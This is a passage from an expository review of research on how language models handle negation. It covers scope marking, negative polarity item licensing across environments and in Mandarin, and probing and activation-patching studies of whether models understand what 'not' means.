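| the sentence with brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |
| a list of 0s and 1s, with 1 for each item in the scope | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.7 |

Qwen3-4B clearly beat the rule when it copied out the scope or put brackets around it, but did much worse than the rule when it had to give only the scope's last word. A stable representation of the scope should have supported both answers, since anyone who has correctly marked the whole scope can read off its last word. GPT-J-6B barely beat the rule in one format and fell far below it in the others.

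The zeros are probably weak evidence about scope. The list for the example sentence has eleven digits, although the sentence has only seven words and a period, presumably because the tags or parts of words count as separate items. A model would have to work out this convention from the examples and then count without a mistake. Both models struggled even with the simpler task of naming the negative word, where they were right less often (62.0% and 64.3%) than a program that always answered "not" (64.7%). Some of the errors on scope may therefore come from failing to infer the task.

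Yanaka and Yamamoto also looked for an internal representation of the task. They averaged the activity of ten attention heads over many prompts with examples to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without examples. They also tried replacing part of the state instead of adding to it. On sentences that a model had solved with examples, these vectors restored up to 90% of the correct answers for naming the negative word in GPT-J-6B and up to 80% in Qwen3-4B. For marking the scope, the vectors restored between 0% and 50%.

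That difference may mean that the models lack a compact representation of scope, but Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest it could instead arise because the task requires several words of output. Both models are also small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models, which might mark the scope correctly in all four formats if someone explained the task.

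## Have models learned one licensing rule or many?

A model that knows where the scope of "not" ends must still learn that "few", "only" and "if" also license "ever". It could learn this as a list of word pairs, such as "not … any", "if … any" and "hardly … ever", each from its own examples. Or it could group the licensors by a shared property, such as downward entailment (support for inferences from general to specific terms), and learn once that the whole group licenses NPIs.

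A long enough list of licensors and a general rule predict the same judgments of familiar sentences, but different judgments when the model has never seen a licensor with an NPI in training. Researchers could test this with an invented quantifier like "blick", or with a real licensor if they deleted from the training text every sentence in which it licenses an NPI.

Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) did the latter in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, after examining the model's vectors and weights. Their models were LSTMs trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, and were the same size as the one Jumelet and Hupkes had tested.

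### A probe for unfamiliar licensors

The test sentences came from the nine environments of Warstadt and colleagues, each with a licensor or its non-licensing substitute. Jumelet and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell the two versions apart from the model's vector just before the NPI, for example after "Only the boys had" and "Even the boys had". The model's output layer computes the probability of "ever" from this vector. That layer is linear, so a linear probe should be able to find any information about licensing that it uses.

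The probe was right 97% of the time when its training data included all nine environments. But it could have learned nine separate cues, so the team also trained it on eight environments and tested it on the ninth.

| Environment left out | Licensor / substitute | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| negative determiners | no / some | 97 |
| "only" | only / even | 94 |
| adverbs | rarely / sometimes | 93 |
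| embedded questions | wonder whether / say that | 93 |
| sentential negation | not / really | 91 |
| conditionals | if / while | 81 |
| simple questions | did the boy / the boy did | 80 |
| quantifiers | every / some | 78 |
| superlatives | oldest / old | 66 |

A probe trained without examples of "not" still recognized its effect 91% of the time. Some of that success may come from the similarity of "not" to "no" and "rarely", which were in the training data. The 94% result for "only" is more impressive because none of the other eight environments resembles it as closely. Superlatives seem to share much less with the other environments.

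### The weights for "ever"

The model might have this information without using it to predict NPIs. To check, Jumelet and colleagues compared the probe with the model's output layer. For each of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, the output layer has a list of 650 weights, which it multiplies with the current vector to get a score for that word. The probe also has 650 weights. If the weights for "ever" and the probe's weights point in similar directions, a change in the vector that moves the probe toward "downward entailing" will also make "ever" more probable.

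The team ranked all 50,000 words by how similar their weights were to the probe's. The median rank of 11 NPIs was 9. The best possible median is 6, which would require NPIs to take the first six places, and a random ordering would give about 25,000. Probes trained on a single environment matched the NPI weights less well, with median ranks of 28 for sentential negation, 1,121 for conditionals and 14,124 for simple questions. So the NPI weights fit what the environments have in common better than they fit any one environment.

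This reasoning may be circular. In a model that predicts NPIs well, the vectors before "ever" differ partly because "ever" is likely in one version and unlikely in the other. The probe may have picked up only the probability the model assigns to an NPI, in which case its weights would resemble those of NPIs.

Jumelet and colleagues therefore removed every sentence containing any of 40 NPIs from the training text and trained new models, which could not learn from this text where words like "ever" occur. A probe trained on all nine environments still reached 95%, and a probe trained without sentential negation reached 86% on it. So the models had grouped the environments by something other than the presence of NPIs.

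It is still unclear what that something is. The experimenters themselves say it may be some property that goes with the inferences the environments support, rather than the inferences themselves, and the models never had to judge an inference.

### Deleting the examples with "not"

The last experiment tested the word-pair explanation directly. For each environment, the team deleted the training sentences in which an NPI came after one of that environment's licensors. With adverbs, for instance, they deleted sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept ones like "Mary rarely ate cookies". They trained three models on each of the nine filtered texts. A model was counted as correct if it gave the NPI a higher probability after the licensor than after the substitute.

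The table also shows how common each environment is as a licensor. These shares come from counts in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2021), which used the same Wikipedia text but a longer list of NPIs.

| Environment | Correct, full text | Correct, filtered text | Share of the advantage over guessing lost | Share of licensed NPIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conditionals | 80 | 65 | 50% | 9% |
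| sentential negation | 82 | 69 | 41% | 50% |
| quantifiers | 79 | 69 | 34% | 13% |
| "only" | 84 | 74 | 29% | 6% |
| adverbs | 88 | 81 | 18% | 2% |
| simple questions | 72 | 68 | 18% | 1% |
| superlatives | 76 | 72 | 15% | 2% |
| negative determiners | 93 | 89 | 9% | 15% |
| embedded questions | 85 | 83 | 6% | 2% |

The drop for sentential negation, from 82% to 69%, is too large to call slight, though Jumelet and colleagues describe the drops that way. Guessing gives 50%, so the model's advantage over chance fell from 32 points to 19, a loss of about two fifths. The weights changed more sharply, with the median rank of NPIs for this environment going from 28 to 1,152.

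But a model that relied only on word pairs should have lost its whole advantage. It might even have learned that NPIs do not follow "not" and scored below 50%, because the filtered text still contained many sentences with "not" and none of them had a listed NPI after it. The model instead preferred NPIs after "not" in 69% of cases, presumably because "not" resembled other licensors.

The drop may have occurred because the model lost specific knowledge about "not", or because it was trained on too few NPIs in general, since about half of all licensed NPIs in the text depend on sentential negation. A shortage of NPIs cannot explain the whole pattern, though. Conditionals account for only 9% of licensed NPIs, yet deleting those examples halved the model's advantage. The model seems to have learned about "if" largely from sentences with "if".

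### Learning one environment from another

Weber and colleagues studied the same problem by tracking LSTMs during training. If a model learns a shared rule, learning how "not" works should reduce the number of examples it needs to learn rarer licensors.

They counted how many examples of each environment a model had been trained on when it reached 95% of its final accuracy on that environment. Models needed fewer examples of rarer environments, with a correlation of 0.89. This is weaker evidence of transfer between licensors than it looks, because the correlation could appear without any transfer. If a model reached the threshold for every environment at the same moment, simply because its English had improved, it would by then have been trained on about 70 times as many NPIs under sentential negation as in simple questions, because NPIs are about 70 times as common there.

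Weber and colleagues ran a second experiment to rule out the possibility that general knowledge of English was responsible. They trained models on texts in which only one environment licensed NPIs, and replaced sentences containing NPIs licensed by other environments with neutral sentences of the same length. In seven of the nine environments, a model trained on the full text learned faster and ended with higher accuracy than a model trained with NPIs in that environment only, and the benefit was largest for rare environments.

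This shows transfer, but perhaps not of a licensing rule. When NPIs appear only in simple questions, the training data contain about ten of them in 100,000 sentences. A model trained on so few may not have learned how to use "ever" at all, let alone what licenses it. The deletion experiment is better in this respect, because its training data still included "ever" with all the other licensors.

### NPIs that need different licensors

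English NPIs differ in which environments allow them, so a single rule for all of them would be wrong. DeCarlo, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *NPIs Aren't Exactly Easy*, tested whether models capture which NPI goes with which licensor, using eight NPIs, nine environments, and judgments adapted from Hoeksema's work.

| NPI | Environments that license it |
|---|---|
| any, ever | all nine |
| remotely; "any" in "any better" | all except superlatives |
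| yet | all except wh-questions and "all of the" |
| anymore, squat | negation and "the only" |
| exactly | negation |

An example with "exactly" is "None of the students have exactly been getting good grades". The table does not fit a simple scale of strength like Zwarts's, because "yet" occurs with superlatives but not in wh-questions, while the "any" of "any better" occurs in wh-questions but not with superlatives.

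The team tested 89 transformers with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. For each combination, they measured how much a licensor raised the NPI's probability over a baseline such as "*The laws have done any harm". They then correlated these increases with the yes-or-no judgments.

The match varied widely across NPIs. Models did well on "exactly", which only negation licenses, but often did badly on "anymore" and "squat". Güven and colleagues cite "exactly" as evidence that NPIs with fewer licensors are easier to learn, but DeCarlo and colleagues found the opposite across all eight NPIs. Neither conclusion is secure. All nine environments license "any" and "ever", and the team describes leaving the baseline out of the correlations, so these two NPIs would have no unlicensed case for comparison.

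Conditionals gave good results in all three types of model that the team tested, but in the left-to-right models the correlation for embedded wh-questions, such as "I wonder which laws have done any harm", was close to zero. DeCarlo and colleagues suggest that conditionals are easy because "if" is such an obvious marker. That agrees with the LSTMs' large loss on conditionals after NPIs under "if" were deleted. Both results would make sense if models treat "if" partly as a special case.

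The team left negation out of the correlations for separate environments because it licenses all eight NPIs and so gives no contrast. Where they did include negation, they used "no" or "none of the", never "not".

### Swapping parts of the internal state

Probabilities cannot show whether a model handles "if" and "no" by the same internal process. Activation patching, which swaps parts of a model's internal state between two sentences, can do so at least in part. Take the beginnings "No student has liked" and "The student has liked", where "any" can follow only the one with "No":

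1. Run the model on both beginnings and save the values that each of its components produces.
2. Run it again on "The student has liked", but replace the value of one component with the value saved from "No student has liked".
3. See whether "any" becomes more probable.
4. Repeat the swap in the other direction and see whether "any" becomes less probable.

The component may be an attention head or an MLP block, which processes each word's vector separately. Researchers can also swap a word's whole vector at one layer. If the swap changes the probability of "any", the model's prediction depends on that component or vector.

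In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) used a related method to follow the effect of "no" through Pythia 1B, a left-to-right model with a billion parameters. Their method swaps only the part of a vector that lies along one learned direction. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed any", information about "no" moved first to "that", then to "has" in the middle layers, and then in later layers to "landed", from which the model predicts "any".

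This route developed in stages. Early in training, the information went straight from "no" to the last word. The stop at "has" appeared by step 2,000 of 143,000, and the stop at "that" by step 3,000. But the study followed only one kind of licensor.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, from April 2026, Kumon and Yanaka compared eight.

| Construction | Licensor / substitute |
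|---|---|
| conditional | The host will sleep if / while the guest eats |
| negative determiner | No / The student |
| "only" before the subject | Only / Even the boys have |
| quantifier | These are all / some of the students who showed |
| embedded question | The senators wonder whether / know that the man has found |
| simple question | Has the actor sold / The actor sold |
| superlative | This is the fastest / fast kid that had liked |
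| "the only" | They are the only / upset teachers that |

Clausal "not", the most familiar licensor, is missing. Kumon and Yanaka used "any" and "ever" as the NPIs because all eight constructions license them.

They scored each component with a version of a measure from Arora and colleagues. The original compares the probabilities of two words, such as "any" and "some", after the same beginning. But "some" is acceptable with or without a licensor, so Kumon and Yanaka compared the probability of the NPI alone after the two beginnings. For the sentences about the student, the score is:

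log [ P(any | No…) / P(any | The…) × P*(any | The…) / P*(any | No…) ]

P is the ordinary probability and P* is the probability after the swap. Suppose "any" has a probability of 0.08 after "No student has liked" and 0.01 after "The student has liked", a ratio of 8. If a component plays no role in licensing, the swap changes neither probability and the score is log(8 × 1/8) = 0. If the component carries all the relevant information, the swap exchanges the two probabilities and the score is log(8 × 8), or about 4.2 with natural logarithms.

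### A shared mechanism for "who" but not for "any"

For comparison, Kumon and Yanaka also studied sentences like "The man knows who the teacher liked". This sentence can end after "liked" because "who" is understood as the verb's object. If "that" replaced "who", the verb would need an object after it, such as "her". Linguists call the link between "who" and the empty object position a filler-gap dependency. The study covered seven constructions of this kind, including "It was the man that the boss scared".

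In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads in the middle layers accounted for much of the NPI licensing in all seven constructions. Larger Pythia models and two sizes of Gemma 3 also had a mechanism shared across these constructions.

The results for NPIs were less uniform. With "No student", information about the licensor reached the last word in earlier layers than in other constructions. In conditionals and superlatives, the attention and MLP blocks with the highest scores at the last word differed from each other. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that NPI licensing has no single shared mechanism of the kind Jumelet and colleagues had proposed. They suggest that each licensor may require its own combination of structural and semantic information.

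The evidence for this is weaker than for the filler-gap result. The detailed NPI scores come from Pythia 1B alone, and the team judged similarity by comparing patterns of scores, which they describe as "slightly different" for NPIs. All seven filler-gap constructions also end in an article, a noun and a verb, as in "the teacher liked", while the words between the licensor and the NPI vary more across the NPI constructions. That variation alone could cause information to take different routes through the model.

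When Kumon and Yanaka strengthened the output of the three filler-gap heads, Pythia 1B also improved noticeably on BLiMP's NPI pairs. They suggest that these heads may help with sentence structure in general. Licensing could then have a common structural part even if the model recognizes "if", "no" and "fastest" in different ways.

### Mandarin "shenme" and English "any"

It is hard to tell from English which general property a model has learned, because most English licensors are both downward entailing and nonveridical (they do not commit the speaker to the truth of the statement). A comparison with Mandarin separates the two properties. The Mandarin words "shenme" ("what") and "shei" ("who") can also mean "something" and "someone", but only in certain environments. Linguists call these words wh-indefinites, and according to one influential account, nonveridical environments license them.

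| Environment | Downward entailing? | Nonveridical? | English "any" | Mandarin "shenme" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negation | yes | yes | acceptable | acceptable |
| "perhaps" | no | yes | unacceptable | acceptable |
| "only" | yes, in the weaker Strawson sense | no | acceptable | predicted to be odd |

"*Perhaps Tom bought anything" is therefore unacceptable, although its Mandarin counterpart is natural. Many multilingual models learn mostly from English text, so they might apply the English pattern to Mandarin. Tang's *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* tested this in November 2026 on 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

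The test sentences combined 48 basic sentences with 21 environments in both languages. Statements ended with "and then went home" because, without such an ending, the Mandarin for "Zhang Wei bought shenme yesterday" is a grammatical question meaning "What did Zhang Wei buy yesterday?"

Adding "perhaps" or "only" changes the probability of a sentence whatever its object is. Tang removed this effect by comparing "anything" with "those things" in every environment. The numbers here are invented:

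| Environment | Log probability with "anything" | Log probability with "those things" | Difference | Change from the plain statement | Licensing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom bought … | −50 | −42 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom didn't buy … | −45 | −43 | −2 | 6 | 1 |
| Only Tom bought … | −52 | −46 | −6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Perhaps Tom bought … | −53 | −45 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The licensing strength in the last column is the change from the plain statement divided by the change under negation. A strength of 1 means the environment licenses "anything" as strongly as negation does.

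Before the main study, Tang required each model to show reliable licensing by negation and questions in both languages. Eleven models qualified. Qwen3-8B did not, because negation had no reliable effect in Mandarin. Dividing by such a small and uncertain effect would have made its scores meaningless.

In all 11 models, adverbs of possibility, necessity and appearance ("perhaps", "surely", "apparently") licensed the Mandarin words. The strengths ranged from 0.42 to 2.33, compared with −0.26 to 0.15 for English "any" in the same environments. "Indeed" and "secretly" helped the Mandarin words significantly less, so the mere presence of an adverb does not explain the result. The result also held in a 32-billion-parameter model that Tang added later. These models had evidently not applied the English pattern to Mandarin.

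### Weak licensing under "only"

The English half of the prediction was less accurate. "Only", "the first to" and "regret" should license "any" but not the Mandarin words. They did license "any" in nearly every model, but weakly, with average strengths of 0.35, 0.54 and 0.25. Many models also gave the Mandarin words some support in these contexts. Only three of the 11 models met Tang's criteria for both halves of the contrast, and the 32-billion-parameter model was no better on the English half than smaller models from the same family.

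The support for "shenme" under "only" may not be a mistake. The native speaker who checked the sentences, an author of the study, accepted many of them in a suitable context, for example if "shei" referred to a particular person somebody had hoped to see.

The weak result for "any" is more puzzling, because "Only Tom bought anything" is good English. Tang had three other language models rate "any" under "only", and they gave it an average of 4.1 out of 5. But an acceptable word can still be improbable. People seldom say "Only Tom bought anything", while "didn't buy anything" is very common, and a model trained to predict text should reflect that difference.

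When Tang asked the models which of two sentences was more natural, all eight that passed a similar check on negation showed the expected contrast for "only". These models seem to have learned more about "only" than their sentence probabilities show.

### Removing the licensing direction

Tang also looked for a common signal inside the models, using these steps:

1. Average the vectors just before the object in sentences with negation, questions and conditionals.
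2. Average the corresponding vectors in sentences without a licensor.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, separately for each language and layer.
4. Run the model again and remove from every vector the part that lies along this direction.

If h is the vector and u is the direction scaled to length 1, the last step replaces h with h − (h · u)u. Tang compared the effect with that of removing 20 random directions.

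In all 11 models, removing the English direction weakened negation's licensing of "any" by 21% to 76%. In eight of them, it also weakened licensing by "only", "the first to" and "regret" taken together, although the direction was defined without them. So in most of the models, licensors as different as "if" and "only" seem to contribute to a common signal that affects "any".

The same English direction affected Mandarin licensing by negation in only four models. This does not establish that the two languages use separate signals, because the method did not work equally well for both. The Mandarin direction weakened Mandarin licensing in seven models and had no detectable effect on it in the other four, so a failure of the English direction in those four is not evidence for or against a shared signal. One of the seven met the criteria for a signal shared by both languages. Tang had also changed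 how the Mandarin sentences were scored after seeing the first model's results, and under the original scoring it was unclear whether the languages shared a signal.

### Different routes to the same signal

English NPI constructions can share a common signal without sharing a mechanism, so the two findings can both be true. Tang and Jumelet and colleagues looked for a common direction in the vectors just before the object or NPI, while Kumon and Yanaka compared the components that carry the information to that position. A model could recognize "if", "no" and "fastest" with different attention heads and still produce a similar signal just before the NPI.

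Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Kumon and Yanaka swapped values only between two versions of the same construction. A direct test could replace the vector at the end of "The host will sleep while the guest eats" with the one at the end of "No student has liked". If the final signal is the same for "no" and "if", "any" should become about as probable after the "while" sentence as it would be with "if" in place of "while".

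The difference between LSTMs and transformers probably matters less than one might expect. *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* extended the deletion method to many grammatical constructions, using LSTMs and transformers of roughly the same size. The transformers predicted text better, but both types generalized about equally well to the deleted material. Repeating the experiment with "not" on a modern transformer would still be useful, since deletion is the only method here that shows what a model does with a licensor it has never seen with an NPI.

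The Mandarin result especially needs such a test. The models' probabilities follow nonveridicality across eight adverbs, but each adverb may have occurred with "shenme" in the training text, so a model could reproduce the pattern with eight separate associations. If a model still accepted "shenme" after "perhaps" when its training text contained no such sentence, a list of word pairs could not explain this.

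For English, the evidence best supports an answer between a single rule and a list of separate rules. The LSTMs trained without any examples of "not" with a listed NPI kept more than half of their advantage on "not", so they had learned something general. But they lost a good deal of that advantage, and the results for "if" and "exactly" suggest that models also learn some facts about individual words.

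## Does correct use of "any" show that a model understands negation?

Negation affects both the form of a sentence and its meaning. In "The farmer didn't own any cows", negation makes "any" acceptable. It also means that "The farmer owned a cow" is false, that the farmer owned no brown cows, and that a speaker can't go on to say where his cow is.

A speaker can understand negation without being able to use "any" correctly, and vice versa. Someone learning English might say "I don't have some money" and still know what the negation does to the claim. A program that stored word pairs such as "not … any" could choose "any" correctly without using "not" to work out what is true.

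The question also bears on theories of licensing. Ladusaw proposed that people accept "any" because of the inferences a sentence supports. If he is right, their ability to use the word correctly depends on their understanding of meaning. A model that used "any" as people do but drew the wrong conclusions from "not" would be making the same judgments in a different way.

### "A hammer is not an insect"

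Early evidence suggested that a model can use "any" correctly without understanding negation. Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) compared the probabilities that BERT gave to a true and a false completion of the same sentence. For "A hammer is an ___", "object" is true and "insect" is false, and adding "not" reverses this. Both sizes of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones.

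In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) created 42,867 negated sentences by inserting negations into factual statements with a missing word. BERT-large assigned "fly" a probability of roughly 60% in "Birds can ___" and roughly 75% in "Birds cannot ___". Across the five models they tested, the correlation between the rankings of possible answers with and without "not" was mostly above 0.85.

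That correlation understates the models' sensitivity to negation. In seven of the eight groups of facts, BERT-large's top prediction changed more often than it stayed the same. Some of the changes were also sensible. For example, BERT-large's top prediction after "Lexus is not owned by" was Ferrari instead of Toyota.

BERT had done much better at filling gaps with NPIs in Warstadt and colleagues' experiment, where it preferred the acceptable word in 76% to 93% of cases. But that task was easier, because the words around an NPI often help a model find the right answer, while "hammer" makes "object" more likely even when the sentence contains "not".

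Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT could learn negation. They trained a new copy on an artificial corpus of sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", in which groups of subjects shared the same properties. The model reproduced about 90% of its training sentences but completed only about 20% of new ones correctly. It did equally badly on new positive sentences, so the difficulty was not specific to negation. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labeled every new sentence correctly.

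### Does a factual sentence test negation?

"A robin is not a ___" has thousands of true completions and no obvious one, and people rarely have a reason to say it. Ettinger therefore added 16 sentences to compare natural and less natural statements. One natural topic was whether a fast-food dinner makes a romantic first date. On natural negated sentences, BERT-base gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one 87.5% of the time and BERT-large did so 100% of the time, but both scored 0% on less natural ones. The good scores come from very few sentences, though, and BERT-large's top candidates for one gap included both "difficult" and "easy".

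Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, object in principle to testing negation with factual items. Someone looking at ostriches might say "Birds cannot fly" about those birds, and someone else might ask it as a question and get the reply "Of course they can!" A model that predicts "fly" after "Birds cannot" may have failed to guess the intended situation, even if it can process "cannot".

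They therefore wrote short texts that contain all the necessary information, such as "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to ___." Repeating "sail" is wrong regardless of what the model has learned about architects. To make this mistake more likely, they often chose a verb that the model had predicted for "Jessica is an architect and she likes to ___".

Gubelmann and Handschuh's best model was a RoBERTa-large that they had trained further on 315,000 sentences from Wikipedia. It repeated the verb in about 8% of the negated texts and 52% of the positive ones. When the second sentence was about a different person, Cleopatra, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, which is acceptable in that case. BERT also repeated the verb less often after a negation, which the researchers took as evidence that earlier studies had been too pessimistic.

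### Controls for an apparent success

Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated part of this experiment and found that the results depended heavily on other words in the text. BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb in 3.3% of the negated texts when the second sentence was a plain one such as "She likes to ___", but in 96.3% when it was "She really does like to ___".

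They also noticed that some of the successes didn't show an understanding of negation. For example, one text introduced Maria, a doctor who "tries to pad as often as possible", and RoBERTa-large completed the next sentence, "She does like to ___", with "teach". If the model also avoids "pad" when the sentence is negated, that isn't evidence that it understood the negation, because it avoided "pad" without the negation too.

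Their own test starts from texts like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." For each model, they kept only the texts for which the model's top prediction repeated the verb. They then made one small change at a time and measured how often the model stopped repeating it.

| Change to the text | Should the model stop? | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
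|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doesn't like to smoke" | yes | 1.2% | 16.5% | 66.9% | 82.8% |
| "isn't happy to" | yes | 3.6% | 44.7% | 27.7% | 64.7% |
| both negations | no | 1.5% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 43.5% |
| "is very happy to" | no | 25.5% | 42.9% | 23.3% | 26.0% |

BERT-large responded to "isn't" nearly half the time, and "very" had almost the same effect (last row), so most of the response to "isn't" could have come from adding any word at all.

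RoBERTa-base responded well to "doesn't", but not when the second sentence used Jessica's name instead of "she". Only RoBERTa-large passed the controls reasonably well. When both sentences named the same person, "doesn't" made RoBERTa-large stop repeating the verb in 64.1% of cases, compared with 2% to 11% when they named different people. But it still predicted the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of the texts with one negation, and it stopped repeating the verb too often in texts with two.

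### Half right on "not", but nearly always moving the right way

Zhou and colleagues returned to single sentences in May 2026, with larger models and prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared two answers, one correct for the positive prompt ("frog") and one for the negated prompt ("mammal"). The models were nearly always right on the positive prompts but right only about half the time on the negated ones.

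They then used a more lenient test, which was whether adding "not" makes "mammal" more probable relative to "frog". Suppose "frog" is 50 times as probable as "mammal" in the positive prompt and twice as probable in the negated one. The model's answer is still wrong, but "not" has moved it in the right direction. Zhou and colleagues call this sensitivity.

| Model | Correct on positive prompts | Correct on negated prompts | Sensitivity | Correct on negated prompts, late attention blocked |
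|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

This matters for the comparison with NPIs because minimal pairs also measure a change in probability. In tests by Güven and colleagues, all the large multilingual models, including those from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, scored above 98% on English NPIs. The models do almost as well on the meaning of "not" when it is scored by sensitivity, which is a similar standard. So part of the apparent gap between form and meaning comes from scoring meaning more strictly than form.

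The errors on negated prompts were systematic. As OLMo 2 trained, its accuracy on them fell sharply before recovering to about half. Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention in the middle and later layers, which promotes words associated with those in the prompt, as "frog" is with "amphibian". The last column of the table shows the results when they stopped these layers from bringing in information from most of the prompt. For each model, they report the best result over all possible starting layers, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

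They also asked how the successful part of the computation works. A model could suppress "frog" and similar words, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes alternatives. They found signs of both in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The middle layers promoted at least one word related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas", in over 80% of the prompts, and suppressed words for the original concept in over 30%. Another language model judged which words were related. The comparison may favor construction, since far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

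### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues built a larger and more varied test by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. A model that had answered "Madrid" to "What is the capital of Spain?" should name something else when asked what is *not* the capital.

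| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 52.6% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.1% |

When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. So they had usually kept track of what the question was about.

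The objection to "Birds cannot fly" also applies here. People seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a reader might suspect a typing error. But memorized facts can't explain all the errors, because two of the benchmarks ask about pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer on 39% of the questions from one and 43% from the other, even though the information was in the picture.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if they used the original answer to decide what to exclude, as earlier psychological studies suggest people do. Yoon and colleagues looked for the reason in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and found three changes under negation:

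- Some attention heads retrieve less information about the original answer.
- Other heads strengthen the category, such as cities.
- Certain neurons promote a favorite member of that category, such as Paris.

The favorite stays much the same whatever the original answer was, so the model tends to fail when the favorite is itself the answer it should avoid, or when the original answer has too much support. The changes also occurred when the model failed, but they were weaker. When the model succeeded, adding the negation reduced the attention that one important head gave to words such as "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model failed, that attention fell from 38.1% to 17.2%.

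This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that models construct something specific to the negated phrase. The difference may be due to how many alternatives each question leaves. "Not gas" leaves few, so "solid" is a natural word to promote, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world.

Training can reduce the errors, but a higher score doesn't always mean better understanding. After ordinary fine-tuning on one benchmark, Gemma changed its answer in 96.8% of that benchmark's cases, up from 58.1%. But within each category of answer, about 92% of its replies were the same word. A model that replies "Paris" to every question about a city will pass most of them, because the original answer is usually a different city. When the original answer was already the most common reply in its category, the fine-tuned model changed it in only 18.8% of cases, fewer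 than before training. Yoon and colleagues' method, which applies a stronger correction when the model is more confident, raised the score to 96.6% with much less repetition.

### Reasoning from a stated assumption

Models do better when the prompt states an assumption and they only have to decide whether a claim follows from it. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, from November 2026, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues propose that this decision requires comparing whether the assumption and the claim describe the same event and whether both are affirmative or both negative.

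| Assumption | Claim | Same event? | Same polarity? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited Rome | John visited Rome | yes | yes | true |
| John did not visit Rome | John visited Rome | yes | no | false |
| John did not visit Rome | John did not visit Rome | yes | yes | true |
| John did not visit Rome | John visited Paris | no | irrelevant | unknown |

As a formula, let m be 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't. Let a and c be the polarities of the assumption and the claim, each +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negative one:

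r = m × a × c

The answer is "true" if r is 1, "false" if r is −1, and "unknown" if r is 0.

Three of seven open models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, scored above 85% on all three tests of this kind. The other four scored below 60% when the events did not match. With one relevant assumption and two irrelevant ones, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Adding or removing "not" in the relevant assumption affected Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one.

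The same size of Gemma 3 that passed these tests repeated more than half of its answers in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. This may be because a true-or-false question doesn't require a model to find an alternative to an answer it is already likely to give.

Doan and colleagues used a form of activation patching to test whether the models make the two comparisons internally. They trained a procedure to find the part of a model's internal state that carries each comparison, then copied that part from one prompt to another. When they copied the polarity comparison between prompts with matching events, the answer changed or stayed the same as predicted in over 99% of cases. They had trained the procedure only on "did not", but the result also held for "failed to", which contains no negative word.

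They also started from prompts whose events did not match and tried to change the answer from "unknown" to "true" or "false". In Qwen3-8B, copying both parts produced the intended answer in 92.3% of cases for "false" and 98.5% for "true". Copying either part alone succeeded in at most 2.8% of cases.

The evidence that the models compute relative polarity itself is weaker. When the copied part came from a prompt with a mismatched event but the same relative polarity, it should have left the answer unchanged, but it did so in at most 13.5% of cases. The procedure may have found something closer to a decision between "true" and "false" than to a general comparison of polarities.

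The models also did less well on more natural text. On 620 examples from an existing collection, Qwen3-8B was right 80.2% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. The hypothesis covers only part of negation. "No one visited Rome" makes "John visited Rome" false, but the formula gives "unknown" because the subjects differ. "No one" also licenses NPIs, so a theory connecting licensing with inference would have to cover it.

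### Where is the cow?

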